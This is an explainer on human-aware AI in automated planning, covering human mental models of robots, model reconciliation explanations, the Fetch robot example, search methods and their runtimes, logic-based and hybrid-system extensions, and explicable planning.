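# Human-aware AI: from explaining plans to aligning objectives

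## What is a human-aware AI system?

A human-aware AI system keeps both its own model of the task and a model of what a person believes about the system and expects it to do. It uses both models when it acts, explains itself or interprets an instruction. The approach comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, and most of the work dates from 2016 onwards. Researchers first used it to produce explanations and behaviour that people can follow. Since Mechergui and Sreedharan's *Goal Alignment* (2023), they have also applied it to value alignment, the problem of making the results of a system's behaviour match what its user intended.

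Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-aware AI*, explains the idea with an example. A user asks a robot to make a cup of tea, and the robot pours cold water over the tea bag. The robot cannot safely handle a kettle, but it can put a cup with water and a tea bag into a microwave, so starting with cold water makes sense. The user does not know about the problem with the kettle and expected hot water, so the robot seems to have made a mistake.

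An engineer who had worked on the robot's gripper would have watched the same thing without surprise. The user is surprised because of what they believe about the robot, and a system that reasons only about water, cups and kettles cannot predict this surprise. It must also represent what the user thinks it can do. Sreedharan traces both puzzling behaviour and misunderstood instructions to this kind of expectation mismatch, a difference between the actions or outcomes the person expects from the system and the actual ones.

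### Planning problems

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), the field's textbook, defines a planning problem as a tuple M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is a set of fluents, facts about the world that can be true or false, such as "the hand is tucked". A state is the set of fluents that are true at a given moment. A is the set of actions. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), which must be true before the agent can perform it. Its effects are to make the fluents in adds(a) true and those in dels(a) false. The agent can perform a in state s only if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is then (s − dels(a)) ∪ adds(a). I is the starting state. G is the goal, which usually fixes the values of only a few fluents. C gives each action a cost.

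A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can perform in order from I, ending in a state where G holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A plan is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) works through an example with the Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. The Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. In its model, the action "move" therefore has the preconditions "hand tucked" and "crouched", and the action "tuck" makes both true. If the goal is to get a block from location 1 to location 2, the optimal plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down.

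Someone who has never worked with a Fetch is unlikely to know about the toppling. In this person's model, "move" requires only that the robot be at its starting point, so three steps are enough (pick up, move, put down). If plans are judged by their number of steps, the robot's four-step plan is optimal in its own model but not in the person's, where the tucking looks like a waste of time. The framework defines a plan that calls for explanation as one with this mismatch. Chakraborti and colleagues reason that a person with the same model and reasoning ability as the robot will find nothing odd in the best available plan. This is a strong assumption about people, since it treats the observer as being as good a planner as the machine.

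Problems of this kind also assume that every action has one certain result. Where results are uncertain, researchers use a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP also has states and actions, but it gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. In place of a goal, it has a reward function, which assigns a number to each step according to the state and the action taken. Because nobody can know in advance which states will come up, the solution is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, rather than a fixed sequence of actions. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. If the robot could lift the kettle but dropped it one time in ten, an MDP could account for both the faster cup of tea and the risk of scalding. MDPs matter most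 for the later work on badly chosen rewards, such as *Expectation Alignment* (2024). The human-aware framework works with either formalism. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) requires only that an agent be able to derive decisions, or expected decisions, from its model.

### The models and their names

The robot model contains the actions, starting state and goal that the system plans with. In this literature, "robot" means any AI agent, including software with no body. The human mental model is what the person believes the robot model to be. In the tea example, the human mental model includes a way of using the kettle, but the robot model doesn't. The person also has their own task model, which they use to plan their own actions. It covers what they can do, what they want and what they know about the world. In the example,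 it includes the user's ability to walk over and boil the water.

The symbols for these models have changed. The 2017 paper on the Fetch has only two models, the robot model M^R and the human mental model M^H. A year later, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2018), in *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, used M^H for the person's own task model instead and renamed the human mental model M^R_h. Zahedi and colleagues state the rule behind the newer symbols most clearly. The superscript shows whom the model describes, the subscript shows who holds it, and the subscript is dropped when the two are the same. So M^R_h is the human's model of the robot.

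| Model | 2017 notation | Later notation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot model | M^R | M^R |
| Human mental model | M^H | M^R_h |
| Person's own task model | – | M^H |
| Robot's model of the person's own task model | – | M^H_r |

From here on, M^R is the robot model and M^H is the human mental model, following the 2017 notation. The person's own task model is written out in full.

Research on human-robot teams had long given robots a model of the human teammate's abilities and goals, which a robot can use to help someone finish a job or to avoid needing the same tool at the same time. Chakraborti and colleagues add the human's mental model of the robot, and present this addition as the basic thesis of the newer work on explanation. A robot could have a flawless model of its user's goals and abilities and still baffle the user if it ignored what the user expects of it.

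M^R and M^H also differ in kind. Sreedharan and colleagues call M^R an executable model, since the robot can carry out the plans that follow from it. They call M^H a model of expectation, and the robot may not be able to carry out the plans that follow from it. The user's plan for the tea, for example, uses a kettle that the robot cannot lift, so the robot cannot simply adopt M^H and do as expected. In practice, the robot works with an estimate of M^H, because the model itself is in the user's head.

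The robot's model, M^R, can be wrong as well. The robot can only explain its plans using what that model contains, so if the model is wrong about the kettle, the explanations will be too. Zahedi and colleagues account for this by adding another model, of the task as it really is, which neither the robot nor the person fully knows. They also let the person act, whereas in the original framework the person only observed the robot and tried to make sense of its decisions.

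### Theory of mind

The tea robot lacks what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. The term goes back to a 1978 paper in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. The usual way to check for it in children is the Sally-Anne test, which is based on an experiment that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and go away. A second doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. A child who points to the box has only reported where the marble is. To point to the basket, the child has to keep in mind that Sally has a belief the child knows is false, and work out what she would do because of it.

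Predicting the tea drinker's reaction takes the same two steps. The system has to recognize that the user wrongly believes the robot can use the kettle, then infer what the user will expect from that belief. It stores the false belief in M^H. Unlike Sally's belief, which is about a marble, the user's belief is about the robot, so the robot has to model the user's model of it. Further levels are possible, such as what the user thinks the robot thinks the user believes. Zahedi and colleagues stop early because people seldom reason through many such levels in practice and most existing systems avoid them.

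Human-aware planning does not need to claim that AI systems literally have a theory of mind. M^H is a planning problem like any other, with fluents and preconditions, and it is adequate if it predicts what will surprise the user. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, say that they use "model" as a heuristic tool and assert nothing about how humans or machines actually think. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025), in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, argue that researchers who credit AI systems with theory of mind are really talking about predictions of behaviour and corrections of bias, and that success on laboratory tests written for individual humans shows mimicry. This may well be a fair criticism of some claims about language models, but it does little to undermine human-aware planning.

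The idea also appears under other names, such as the "mental world model" proposed in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025). With this model, an agent represents its users' beliefs, goals and preferences alongside its model of the physical world. The planning literature focuses more narrowly on the user's beliefs about the agent and what follows from them.

### Three asymmetries

Sreedharan's one-page conference abstract *Human-Aware AI* (2023) explains expectation mismatch using an idea from research on autism. Damian Milton's "double empathy problem" attributes the difficulty between autistic and non-autistic people to differences between the two groups rather than to a defect in one of them. Sreedharan sees a similar but worse problem between people and AI systems, and he divides their differences into those of knowledge, inferential ability and vocabulary.

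The kettle example shows an asymmetry in knowledge. M^R and M^H differ, and the difference can be in any part of the planning problem. For the Fetch, it is in the preconditions of an action. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2020) describes a rescue scenario in which it is in the starting state. A commander outside a damaged building has the old map, while the robot inside has found a corridor blocked by debris. A person can also be mistaken about the goal.

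Two parties can share every fact and still reach different plans because of an asymmetry in inferential ability, as when one searches further ahead. People have limited time and memory, and machines range from optimal planners to quite poor ones. The ability that a person ascribes to the other party also matters. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move. The onlookers know the rules and can see the board, but they are surprised because they did not think the toddler could find the move, so explaining the rules to them would not help.

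Vocabulary is the last of the three. A person thinks of the tea in terms of bags, cups and dipping, while the robot may have planned in joint angles, or with a neural network whose internal representations mean nothing to a lay user. This makes it hard for the robot to explain its plan and for the user to give it instructions. If the robot cannot tell good tea bags from cheap ones, the user cannot ask for the good ones, however they phrase the request. Even a shared word can mislead if the person and the robot use it for different things.

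According to Sreedharan, the first two asymmetries are sources of the confusion, and the third makes it harder to clear up. The distinction affects what a system should do next, because explaining a missing concept takes more than the single sentence that can supply a missing fact.

### Where the name comes from

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, did more than anyone else to establish "human-aware AI" as the name of a field. It was the special theme of the 2016 International Joint Conference on AI (IJCAI), with the tagline "Why intentionally design a dystopian future and spend time being paranoid about ..." The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) has had a track for it at its conference since 2018. Kambhampati made the case for human-aware AI in an AAAI presidential address, published in *AI Magazine* in 2020. His 2022 book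 with Sreedharan and Kulkarni collects his laboratory's formal work.

Kambhampati complains in the address that AI had become famous either for working far away from people, like the rovers on Mars, or for beating them at chess, Go and poker. Researchers were wary of systems that worked with people, partly because they worried that the human would supply the intelligence unnoticed, which would be cheating. Much early work did rely on humans to make up for the machine's weaknesses. Kambhampati sums up that early AI required humans to be AI-aware, when AI should have been human-aware.

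The phrase is older, though accounts of its origin differ. Freedman (2022), in *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI*, dates the coinage to IJCAI 2016. Tulli and colleagues trace "human-aware" to work on task planning for human-robot interaction that Rachid Alami and others published in 2005, in which a robot already had to model human behaviour and infer people's goals. Most likely, roboticists used the adjective first and it became a label for AI more broadly at the 2016 conference.

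### A definition, eventually

Freedman points out that neither the conference track nor Kambhampati's address formally defined the term. Both motivated it and gave examples. Kambhampati describes human-aware systems as goal-directed autonomous systems that can effectively interact, collaborate and team with humans, but this is the desired result and doesn't explain what makes a system human-aware.

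Freedman concludes that what goes on inside a system matters as much as its inputs and outputs in deciding whether it is human-aware. Freedman considers a test that counts a system as human-aware if there are at least two people to whom it would give different answers when all its other inputs are the same. Passing this test is not sufficient, because a random number generator would often pass without taking anyone into account. Nor is it necessary, because a program that reasons carefully about each person it deals with, on a question such as whether it may harm them, would fail if it reached the same answer every time, though it seems fully human-aware.

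In 2024, Tulli and colleagues gave a general definition based on how people had used the term. A system is human-aware if its designers explicitly acknowledge that it will interact with humans at some point in its life, and if its design takes account of human modelling with that interaction in mind. The first condition alone would exclude few systems, since virtually every AI system interacts with people somehow, including the Mars rovers. The full definition excludes systems built as lone problem-solvers, with the human added as an afterthought. Their example is AlphaFold, whose makers designed it around predicting how proteins fold rather than around the people who would use it.

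The definition also distinguishes human-aware AI from two related terms. Human-centred AI aims to improve the user's experience and may do so without a detailed model of human behaviour. Human-compatible AI refers to a set of problems, mostly in safety and ethics. A human-aware system can still be bad at dealing with people, and Tulli and colleagues hold that studies with human subjects are the most reliable way to find out whether it is.

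Under one clause, which fits poorly with the rest of the definition, a system still qualifies as human-aware if its designers considered the human and decided that explicit modelling was unnecessary. Two identical programs could therefore be classified differently because one team had thought about users and the other had not. Freedman wanted to look inside the system, whereas this definition depends on how the system was designed. That is defensible for what Tulli and colleagues call a "design oriented paradigm", but it makes the category much wider than the class of systems that keep an M^H next to their M^R.

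Their own survey gives an idea of how much wider the broad sense is. They searched for papers on planning and human modelling from four major AI conferences between 2020 and 2023, found 312, and kept 46 after reading. Most of these model what the person knows, mainly the person's own model of the task. Few model what the person believes about the system. Fewer papers model the person's inferential ability than their knowledge, and the fewest model their vocabulary. The sample is small, and they suspect that papers from robotics venues would more often treat the person as a supervisor or teammate and less often as an end user. Still, most recent systems that are human-aware in the broad sense would not have predicted the trouble with the tea. The papers that do keep an explicit model of the person come mostly from research on explanation. A popular method there is model reconciliation, which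 explains a plan by correcting the beliefs that make it look wrong.

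## How does a system explain a plan by correcting what the listener believes?

Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation in 2017 as an alternative to what they call explanation as soliloquy. In older research on explaining plans, the planner justified its decisions using only its own model, and researchers assumed that this would also help the listener. It may well help an engineer who knows the system well enough to debug it. But most people judge a justification by what they already believe about the system, so even a correct one can puzzle them if those beliefs are wrong. Suppose the Fetch robot explains that it tucked its arm so that its hand would be tucked when it moved. This is true, but a user who doesn't know that the robot has to be in that position to move still won't understand why it tucked its arm.

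Chakraborti and colleagues note that a robot can avoid having to explain its plan by choosing one that already makes sense in M^H, the human mental model, but this restricts its choices and is not always possible. In model reconciliation, the robot keeps its plan and explains it by correcting M^H.

Chakraborti and colleagues base their standard for a good correction partly on psychology. Tania Lombrozo had described people's explanations as typically contrastive, meaning that they account for why one thing happened rather than another. Chakraborti's team infers that a correction should show the listener both that the plan works and that no alternative would have been better. Earlier methods for repairing planning models had mostly aimed only for a plan that works.

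### The model reconciliation problem

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M. The cost is infinite if the agent cannot carry out π in M or if π does not reach the goal. Let C\*(M) be the lowest cost of any plan in M. A model reconciliation problem consists of the robot model M^R, the human mental model M^H and a plan π\* that is optimal in M^R, so that C(π\*, M^R) = C\*(M^R). The plan needs explaining when C(π\*, M^H) > C\*(M^H). If every action costs 1, the Fetch's plan costs 4 in the human mental model, where the lowest-cost plan costs 3.

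The 2017 paper takes M^H as given and assumes that it is written in the same formal language as M^R. This lets the robot compare the two models piece by piece. A function Γ turns each model into a set of small statements, one for each fluent in the starting state and the goal, each precondition, added effect and deleted effect of an action, and each action's cost. For the Fetch, Γ(M^R) includes the statement "move-has-precondition-hand-tucked". The difference between the models, Γ(M^R) Δ Γ(M^H), consists of the statements that appear in only one of the two sets.

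An edit adds one statement to the person's set or removes one. It can only add statements that are in Γ(M^R) and only remove statements that are not, so each edit is true as far as the robot knows. (Without this restriction, a planner could offer explanations that contradict its own model.) An explanation is a set of edits that turns M^H into a new model M′ in which the plan is closer to optimal than before:

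C(π\*, M′) − C\*(M′) < C(π\*, M^H) − C\*(M^H)

By this definition, a listener can receive an explanation and still think the robot wasted some effort. The listener can also reject the edits and argue for changes to the robot model, though Chakraborti and colleagues do not work out how that conversation would go.

### Four requirements and four types of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues set four requirements for an explanation beyond narrowing the gap. An explanation is *complete* if the plan is optimal in the corrected model, so that C(π\*, M′) = C\*(M′). It is *monotonic* if the plan also stays optimal whatever further true corrections the person learns. *Conciseness* means having few corrections, because the person must make sense of each one. *Computability* is how easily the robot can find the explanation. These requirements often conflict. For example, an explanation that takes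 almost no effort to compute may be very hard to understand.

The simplest approach, called a plan patch explanation, is to list every difference between the system's model and the listener's that concerns an action in the plan. This can include facts that the listener doesn't need and miss the one that matters. If the user wrongly believes that the Fetch can throw the block to its destination, information about picking up, tucking, moving and putting down won't correct that belief. A model patch explanation avoids such omissions by listing every difference between the two models, however many there are.

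A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of edits that makes the plan optimal in the listener's model. It leaves the listener's other mistakes alone. Chakraborti and colleagues see this as a virtue, and compare it to doctors, who tell their patients less than they tell other doctors, and to schools, which teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set of edits that is both complete and monotonic. Chakraborti and colleagues compare the types as follows:

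| Explanation | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | no | yes | no | yes |
| Model patch | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Minimally complete | yes | yes | no | ? |
| Minimally monotonic | yes | yes | yes | ? |

In the worst case, finding either kind of minimal explanation requires searching every combination of the differences between the system's model and the listener's.

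### The Fetch, fact by fact

The user's model of the Fetch robot lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked hand, moving requires a crouch, and tucking also lowers the torso. The user knows that the robot can crouch, but thinks of this as a separate action. These three differences give eight versions of the user's model to consider, from the one they start with to the one that matches the robot's.

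| Facts the user has learned | Cheapest plan in the user's model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 steps, with no tucking or crouching | no |
| moving requires a tucked hand | 4 steps, with a tuck | yes |
| moving requires a crouch | 4 steps, with a crouch | no, it fails |
| tucking lowers the torso | 3 steps, with no tucking or crouching | no |
| moving requires a tucked hand; moving requires a crouch | 5 steps, with a tuck and a crouch | no, it fails |
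| moving requires a tucked hand; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps, with a tuck | yes |
| moving requires a crouch; tucking lowers the torso | 4 steps, with a tuck or a crouch | yes |
| all three | 4 steps, with a tuck | yes |

Telling the user that moving requires a tucked hand is enough by itself to explain the robot's plan. Once the user knows this, the three-step plan no longer works in their model, and no four-step plan is better than the robot's. Neither of the other facts is enough alone, so this is the only minimally complete explanation.

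However, the explanation can stop working when the user learns another true fact. Suppose they later read in the manual that the Fetch must also crouch before it moves. They still think tucking leaves the torso where it is, so they now expect the robot to tuck and then crouch. When the robot only tucks, its plan looks like a mistake again.

Chakraborti and colleagues give a lasting explanation made up of two facts, that tucking lowers the torso and that moving requires a crouch. A user who knows both will see the plan as optimal, and will still see it that way after learning about the tucked hand. This explanation leaves out the fact that was enough on its own. The paper shows more generally that a minimally complete explanation is never longer than a minimally monotonic one, but the monotonic one need not contain it.

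Minimally monotonic explanations are not always unique either. The pair "moving requires a tucked hand" and "tucking lowers the torso" would also satisfy the definition here, and is arguably better. A user who learns only the pair in the paper will think that the robot could have crouched and driven off with its arm stretched out, at the same cost. If they are steering the robot, they may try this and tip it over. The definition ranks the two pairs equally because it depends only on the number of facts and the robot's own plan. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow edits to be weighted differently, which would be one way to put safety-relevant facts first.

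### Searching from the person's model

To find a minimally complete explanation, the robot searches through versions of the person's model using a form of A\*, a standard search algorithm. The search starts at M^H. At each step, it takes the unexamined model with the fewest edits and solves the planning problem in that model to find the cost of the best plan. If π\* has the same cost in that model, the search stops and returns the edits. Otherwise, it makes every permitted single edit to the model and adds the results to its list of candidates.

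For the Fetch, the search examines the user's original model, finds the three-step plan, and produces three candidate models with one edit each. It stops when it reaches the one in which moving requires a tucked hand. Because the search examines all models with one edit before any with two, the first explanation it finds is always one of the shortest.

Among candidates with equally many edits, the search first tries those whose latest edit concerns an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect, because an edit that affects neither plan can't change which of them has the lower cost. For example, if the person also had false beliefs about how the Fetch charges its battery, the search would first try correcting beliefs about moving and tucking.

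Chakraborti and colleagues prove that when a robot's plan is better than the person expected, showing that the plan works is necessary but not sufficient to explain it, because other mistakes in the person's model can still make some alternative seem better. Suppose a rescue commander believes that a corridor is blocked and expects the robot to go the long way round, but the robot goes through the corridor. Telling the commander that the corridor is open shows that the route works. But if the commander also wrongly believes that a side door leads from the corridor straight to the goal, the robot's route now looks too long.

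### Searching from the robot's model

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from M^R, where all the differences between the two models are settled, and moves towards M^H. It looks for the largest set of facts that the robot can safely leave out, and the remaining facts form the explanation.

The search removes one fact at a time and checks whether the plan is still optimal. If leaving out a set of facts makes the plan no longer optimal, the search rules out every larger set that contains it. It can do this because a monotonic explanation requires the plan to be optimal in the model the person ends up with and in every model between that one and the robot's.

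In the Fetch example, the robot can leave out either of the two facts about moving and the plan will still be optimal. It can't leave out both, because the user would then see no need to tuck. Leaving out "tucking lowers the torso" makes the plan fail immediately, so the search never tests leaving out this fact together with another. It therefore misses the model in which the user knows only that moving requires a tucked hand, even though the plan is optimal there. The search that starts from the person's model finds this one and stops there.

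### How long the searches take

Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on three standard sets of planning problems: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Logistics (delivering packages) and Rover (exploring a planet). They used simulated listeners, not people. To create M^H, they randomly deleted preconditions and effects from the robot's actions, so the listeners had gaps in their knowledge but no invented abilities such as throwing. The table gives the number of facts in each type of explanation and the time taken to find each minimal one.

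| Problem | Differences | Plan patch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 (19 s) | 3 (1,101 s) |
| Rover 4 | 10 | 9 | 1 (13 s) | 1 (3,801 s) |
| Logistics 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 (74 s) | 4 (14 s) |

In the first BlocksWorld problem, the listener has 10 gaps in their knowledge but needs to hear about only 2 of them, or 3 if the explanation must remain valid later. Such savings are the best argument for the method, but they depend on the problem. In Logistics, the minimal explanations contain at least four of the five differences, so the robot could list all five with little extra effort. The paper's comparison marks the plan patch as concise, but in Rover and Logistics it includes nearly all the differences and still doesn't guarantee that the plan will look optimal.

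The shortest lasting explanation in the table took the longest to find because the search had to examine more models. With 10 differences there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible models, and the search examined 128, 64, 32 and 32 of them in the four BlocksWorld problems. In the first problem, the explanation has 3 facts and the robot can leave out the other 7. The search has to confirm that the plan stays optimal for every subset of those 7, and there are 2^7 = 128 subsets. In the Rover problem, the robot can leave out 9 facts, which gives 512 subsets and a search of over an hour. In Logistics, leaving out almost any fact means the plan is no longer optimal, so the search ends early.

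The search for minimally complete explanations also slows sharply as the models diverge. In the second BlocksWorld problem, it took 18 seconds with 3 differences, 109 seconds with 5, 600 seconds with 7 and 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, with 10. One reason is that the robot has to solve a planning problem optimally for each candidate model before it can move to the next. The number of differences doesn't determine the time by itself. The first BlocksWorld problem took only 48 seconds with 10 differences in the same experiment, and in another set of runs, with different random deletions, the second problem took 127 seconds. Still, a real user may well have more than 10 false or missing beliefs about a robot, and few users would wait two hours for an explanation.

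To save time, Chakraborti and colleagues also try an approximate version, which replaces the test for optimality with three easier checks. First, the plan must work in the edited model. Second, either the plan must have a lower cost there than in M^H, or the plan the person expected must no longer work. Third, each action must produce an effect that a later action or the goal needs, and nothing in between may undo that effect. An optimal plan always passes this last check, because removing an action that contributed nothing would lower the plan's cost.

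A plan can pass all three checks without being optimal. In BlocksWorld, the approximate and exact searches found explanations of the same length in about the same time. In two Logistics problems, the approximate search returned 3 facts in 36 seconds, while the exact search took 95 to 100 seconds to find 5. At least 5 facts were needed to make the plan optimal in the simulated listener's model, so that model must still have allowed a better plan after the 3 facts were added.

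### Is optimality enough?

This approach assumes that a plan needs no explanation once it is optimal in the listener's model, which is true only if the listener can plan as well as the robot. A user could know everything the robot knows about a delivery schedule with 40 stops and still not understand why the truck goes north first.

Three of the four researchers, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, later distinguished model reconciliation from inference reconciliation in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (2020). Inference reconciliation helps a listener who has the right model but cannot work out the answer from it. If the listener asks why an action is in the plan, the system can trace a chain from the action's effects to the later actions that need them and on to the goal. If the listener asks why the robot did not follow another plan, the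 system can find the best plan that does what the listener suggests and show that it is no better than the robot's.

These answers use the robot's own model, much like the soliloquies that the 2017 paper criticizes. The criticism applies only when the listener's model differs from the robot's, so a system has to know whether it does before choosing what to say. It may need both kinds of explanation, for instance when the truck's route depends on a closed bridge that the user hasn't heard of and on a calculation that they couldn't do.

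The survey also describes using reconciliation to summarize a plan that is too long to take in. Chakraborti and others, working on a smart meeting room at IBM, ran the process with an empty M^H, as if the listener knew nothing. The resulting summary is the smallest set of links between actions that justifies every step of the plan.

Ties are another weakness. A plan is optimal if no other plan is better, but others may be equally good. A Fetch user who thinks that crouching and tucking are equally good could still reasonably ask why the robot tucked. To answer, the robot would have to mention the requirement for a tucked hand, which the lasting explanation in the paper leaves out.

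In other ways, requiring optimality is too strict. People often accept a plan that seems good enough, and an explanation that removes their last small doubt may take them more effort than it is worth. The 2017 paper suggests that future work could allow for listeners of limited ability by accepting plans within some margin ε of the optimal cost, or plans among the best K. The 2020 survey goes further and replaces optimality with an unspecified property τ. The system and the listener have to end up agreeing that the plan has τ, which could mean that it is optimal, that it works or something else. Model reconciliation then becomes a method for settling a disagreement about whether the plan has τ, and someone has to specify what τ is.

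### Reconciliation in logic

In *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022) represent what the agent knows as a set of logical formulas, KB_a, and what the person knows as another, KB_h. The statement to be explained, φ, such as "this plan is valid" or "this plan is optimal", follows from KB_a but not from KB_h. An explanation is a set of formulas ε from KB_a such that φ follows from KB_h once the person has updated it with ε.

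One can write a planning problem as a set of logical formulas by first fixing the number of time steps. Each fluent and each action gets a true-or-false variable for every step. For the Fetch, one formula would be "if the robot moves at step 3, its hand is tucked at step 3". A Boolean satisfiability solver, which looks for truth values that make all the formulas true together, can then search for a plan. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that a conventional planner can find the plan instead, and the plan's length then determines how many steps to encode for the explanation.

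New information can contradict what a person already believes. If the rescue commander's knowledge base contains "the corridor is open" and the robot adds "the corridor is blocked", the result is inconsistent, and in standard logic anything follows from an inconsistent set. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020) handles this by defining the updated knowledge base as KB_h ∪ ε minus a set γ of old beliefs that must be removed to make the rest consistent. The robot doesn't need to list those beliefs. It says that the corridor is blocked, and the commander is expected to drop the old belief unprompted. In the 2017 version, by contrast, deleting a false statement is a separate edit that makes the explanation longer.

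The logical version also allows two meanings of "follows". A statement follows sceptically if it is true in every way of satisfying the formulas, and credulously if it is true in at least one. Suppose a delivery robot can reach its goal in four steps by either of two routes. "The robot takes the left-hand route" follows credulously but not sceptically, because it is true of only one of the routes. "The robot reaches the goal" follows in both senses if the goal is among the formulas. The robot therefore needs different evidence to show a person that a plan is possible than to show them that there is no alternative.

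The choice of φ determines what the Fetch has to explain. In the user's model, the robot's four-step plan is valid because it reaches the goal, but one step seems pointless. If φ is "this plan is valid", it already follows from KB_h, and the robot has nothing to explain. If φ is "no plan with three steps reaches the goal", it follows only from KB_a, and the explanation is "moving requires a tucked hand". Replacing optimality with validity would therefore miss the user's puzzlement about the extra step, which the example was meant to illustrate.

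In experiments on classical planning problems, Vasileiou and colleagues found their logical method faster than the 2017 search when explanations were long or when plans were short, which keeps the knowledge base small. The advantage on long explanations is expected, because the older search tries all shorter combinations of edits first. The logical method was not faster on problems with long plans and short explanations, so it complements the older search rather than replacing it. The main assumptions of both methods are that the agent knows KB_h in advance and that its own knowledge is correct and complete, so only the person can be mistaken.

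Logic extends the method to a wider range of problems. By using formulas about numbers as well as true-or-false variables, Vasileiou and colleagues can handle hybrid systems, in which separate actions combine with continuous change, such as a battery running down while a robot drives. The most direct objection to requiring optimal plans also arose in work on hybrid systems.

### Is optimality necessary?

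In his doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) raises two objections to explanations that rely on optimal plans. He questions whether explanations need them in general, and he notes that optimal planning for hybrid systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm is guaranteed to give the right answer for every problem. Even whether a plan exists is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so when a planner fails to find one, the user can't tell whether there is none or the planner has reached its limits.

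Undecidability is a decisive objection to using the 2017 search on hybrid systems in general, because the search has to solve a planning problem to optimality at every step and could get stuck on the first. Classical planning avoids this problem because it has a finite number of states, and a planner can in principle go through them all. Some restricted hybrid systems are also decidable, including timed automata, in which the only continuous quantities are clocks.

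Whether an explanation must show that a plan is optimal depends on what puzzles the listener. Someone who asks why the robot bothered to tuck its arm wants to know whether the extra effort was necessary, so the answer must address plans that take less effort. Someone who thought the task was impossible only needs to see that the plan works. Sarwar considers the case where the listener expects a plan but none exists, so there is no plan to check for optimality.

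His example is a warehouse robot that has to carry a box across a grid of cells. It starts with 10 units of charge and uses 2 in most cells, but 4 in cells made slippery by spilled oil. The user doesn't know about the oil or some of the obstacles. They can see that the direct routes are too long for one charge, so they expect the robot to stop at the charging station on the way, but in fact every route fails.

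The method goes through the routes that seem possible in the user's model, at first ignoring the battery. If a route is blocked in the robot model, the robot reports the obstacle and the user's model is updated. If the route is clear, the method checks whether the battery would last according to the user's beliefs. If it wouldn't, the user has no reason to expect that route, so the robot doesn't need to explain anything. The remaining routes seem fine to the user but fail in the robot model. For these, the method looks for an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one were dropped. In the example, this set identifies the oily cells, where the robot would run out of charge before reaching the station.

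Sarwar avoids undecidability by limiting the number of cells the robot can visit, so there are finitely many routes to check. On the warehouse problem and a water-level monitoring problem, explaining why a single plan fails took 0.2 seconds on average. Going through all the plans for a problem took 1,387 seconds, even though the method could skip 44 per cent of them in the warehouse problem and 72 per cent in the water-level problem. Giving up optimality makes reconciliation possible for these systems, but the robot still has to work through every plan the user might have had in mind.

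## When should a system act as expected instead of explaining?

It takes time for a robot to find an explanation and effort for a person to follow it. A robot can sometimes avoid the need for one by doing what the person expects. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be the best plan in its own model, but the people in the room would much prefer either of the other options, however good the explanation.

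A plan is explicable if the robot can carry it out, it reaches the goal in M^R, and its cost in M^H is close to the lowest possible there:

C(π, M^H) ≈ C\*(M^H)

The plan doesn't have to be optimal in M^R. Explicable planning changes the plan to suit M^H, the reverse of model reconciliation. Chakraborti and colleagues measure closeness by cost, but they allow other measures, such as how similar the plan is to the one the person expects. Zhang and colleagues look for the plan that minimizes a weighted sum:

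cost(π) + w · dist(π, π_H)

Here π_H is the plan the person expects, dist is the distance between the two plans, and the weight w determines how much extra cost the robot accepts to get closer to π_H.

### Finding a plan that people expect

The robot needs to predict what the person expects. Sometimes it can use an M^H its designers wrote in advance. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that this is realistic in homes and factories, where there are often norms for how to do a task, and in search and rescue, where the person and the robot may start with the same map. A planner can then search for plans that work in M^R, using M^H to favour the ones the person would expect. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, by Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016), combines a known M^H with a distance function learned from people, because people may not use a plan's cost to judge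 how odd it looks.

Another method turns the two models into one ordinary planning problem. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) describes a merged problem with two copies of every fluent, one for the robot's version of the fact and one for the person's belief about it. A plan has to satisfy the constraints of both models. An optimal plan for the merged problem is the most explicable one, and a standard planner can find it.

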